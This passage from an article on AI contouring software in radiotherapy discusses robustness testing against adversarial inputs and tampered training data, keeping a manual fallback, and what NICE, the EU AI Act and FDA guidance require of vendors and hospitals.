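Mercolli and colleagues would like hospitals to see the risk evaluations behind a product's approval, as well as the threat model and robustness tests, though they don't expect vendors to disclose their products fully. Temple and Rowbottom want more information about the training data, so users can spot patient groups it leaves out.

A useful robustness statement for a liver product would give the perturbation budget in HU, the attacks used, and the Dice score and volume error for the liver alone before and after each attack, including the worst case. The vendor should repeat the tests for each new version.

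If a test fails, the department needs to be able to stop using the software. The College says a fully manual method should always be available, and that staff may need to draw some contours by hand to stay in practice. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* raises the same concern about lost skills, especially for complex cases, where automatic systems are most likely to fail.

### What regulators require

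Regulators already treat human review as part of using contouring software safely. In September 2023, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved contouring products from nine suppliers on the condition that a healthcare professional reviews the contours before anyone uses them. Guberina and colleagues note that systems approved in the United States and Europe for adapting radiotherapy from day to day also require qualified staff to approve the contours and the new plan.

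Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to cause a mistake, which the Act calls "adversarial examples". AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale.

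These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. European device law already requires makers to manage risks and protect their software against unauthorised access.

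A 2023 US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, along with a list of the device's software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers also submit a threat model and the results of security tests. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists altered inputs that mislead a network among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and neither it nor Article 15 sets a perturbation budget or a minimum Dice score under attack. A maker therefore has to choose its own threat model and justify it to the people who assess the product.
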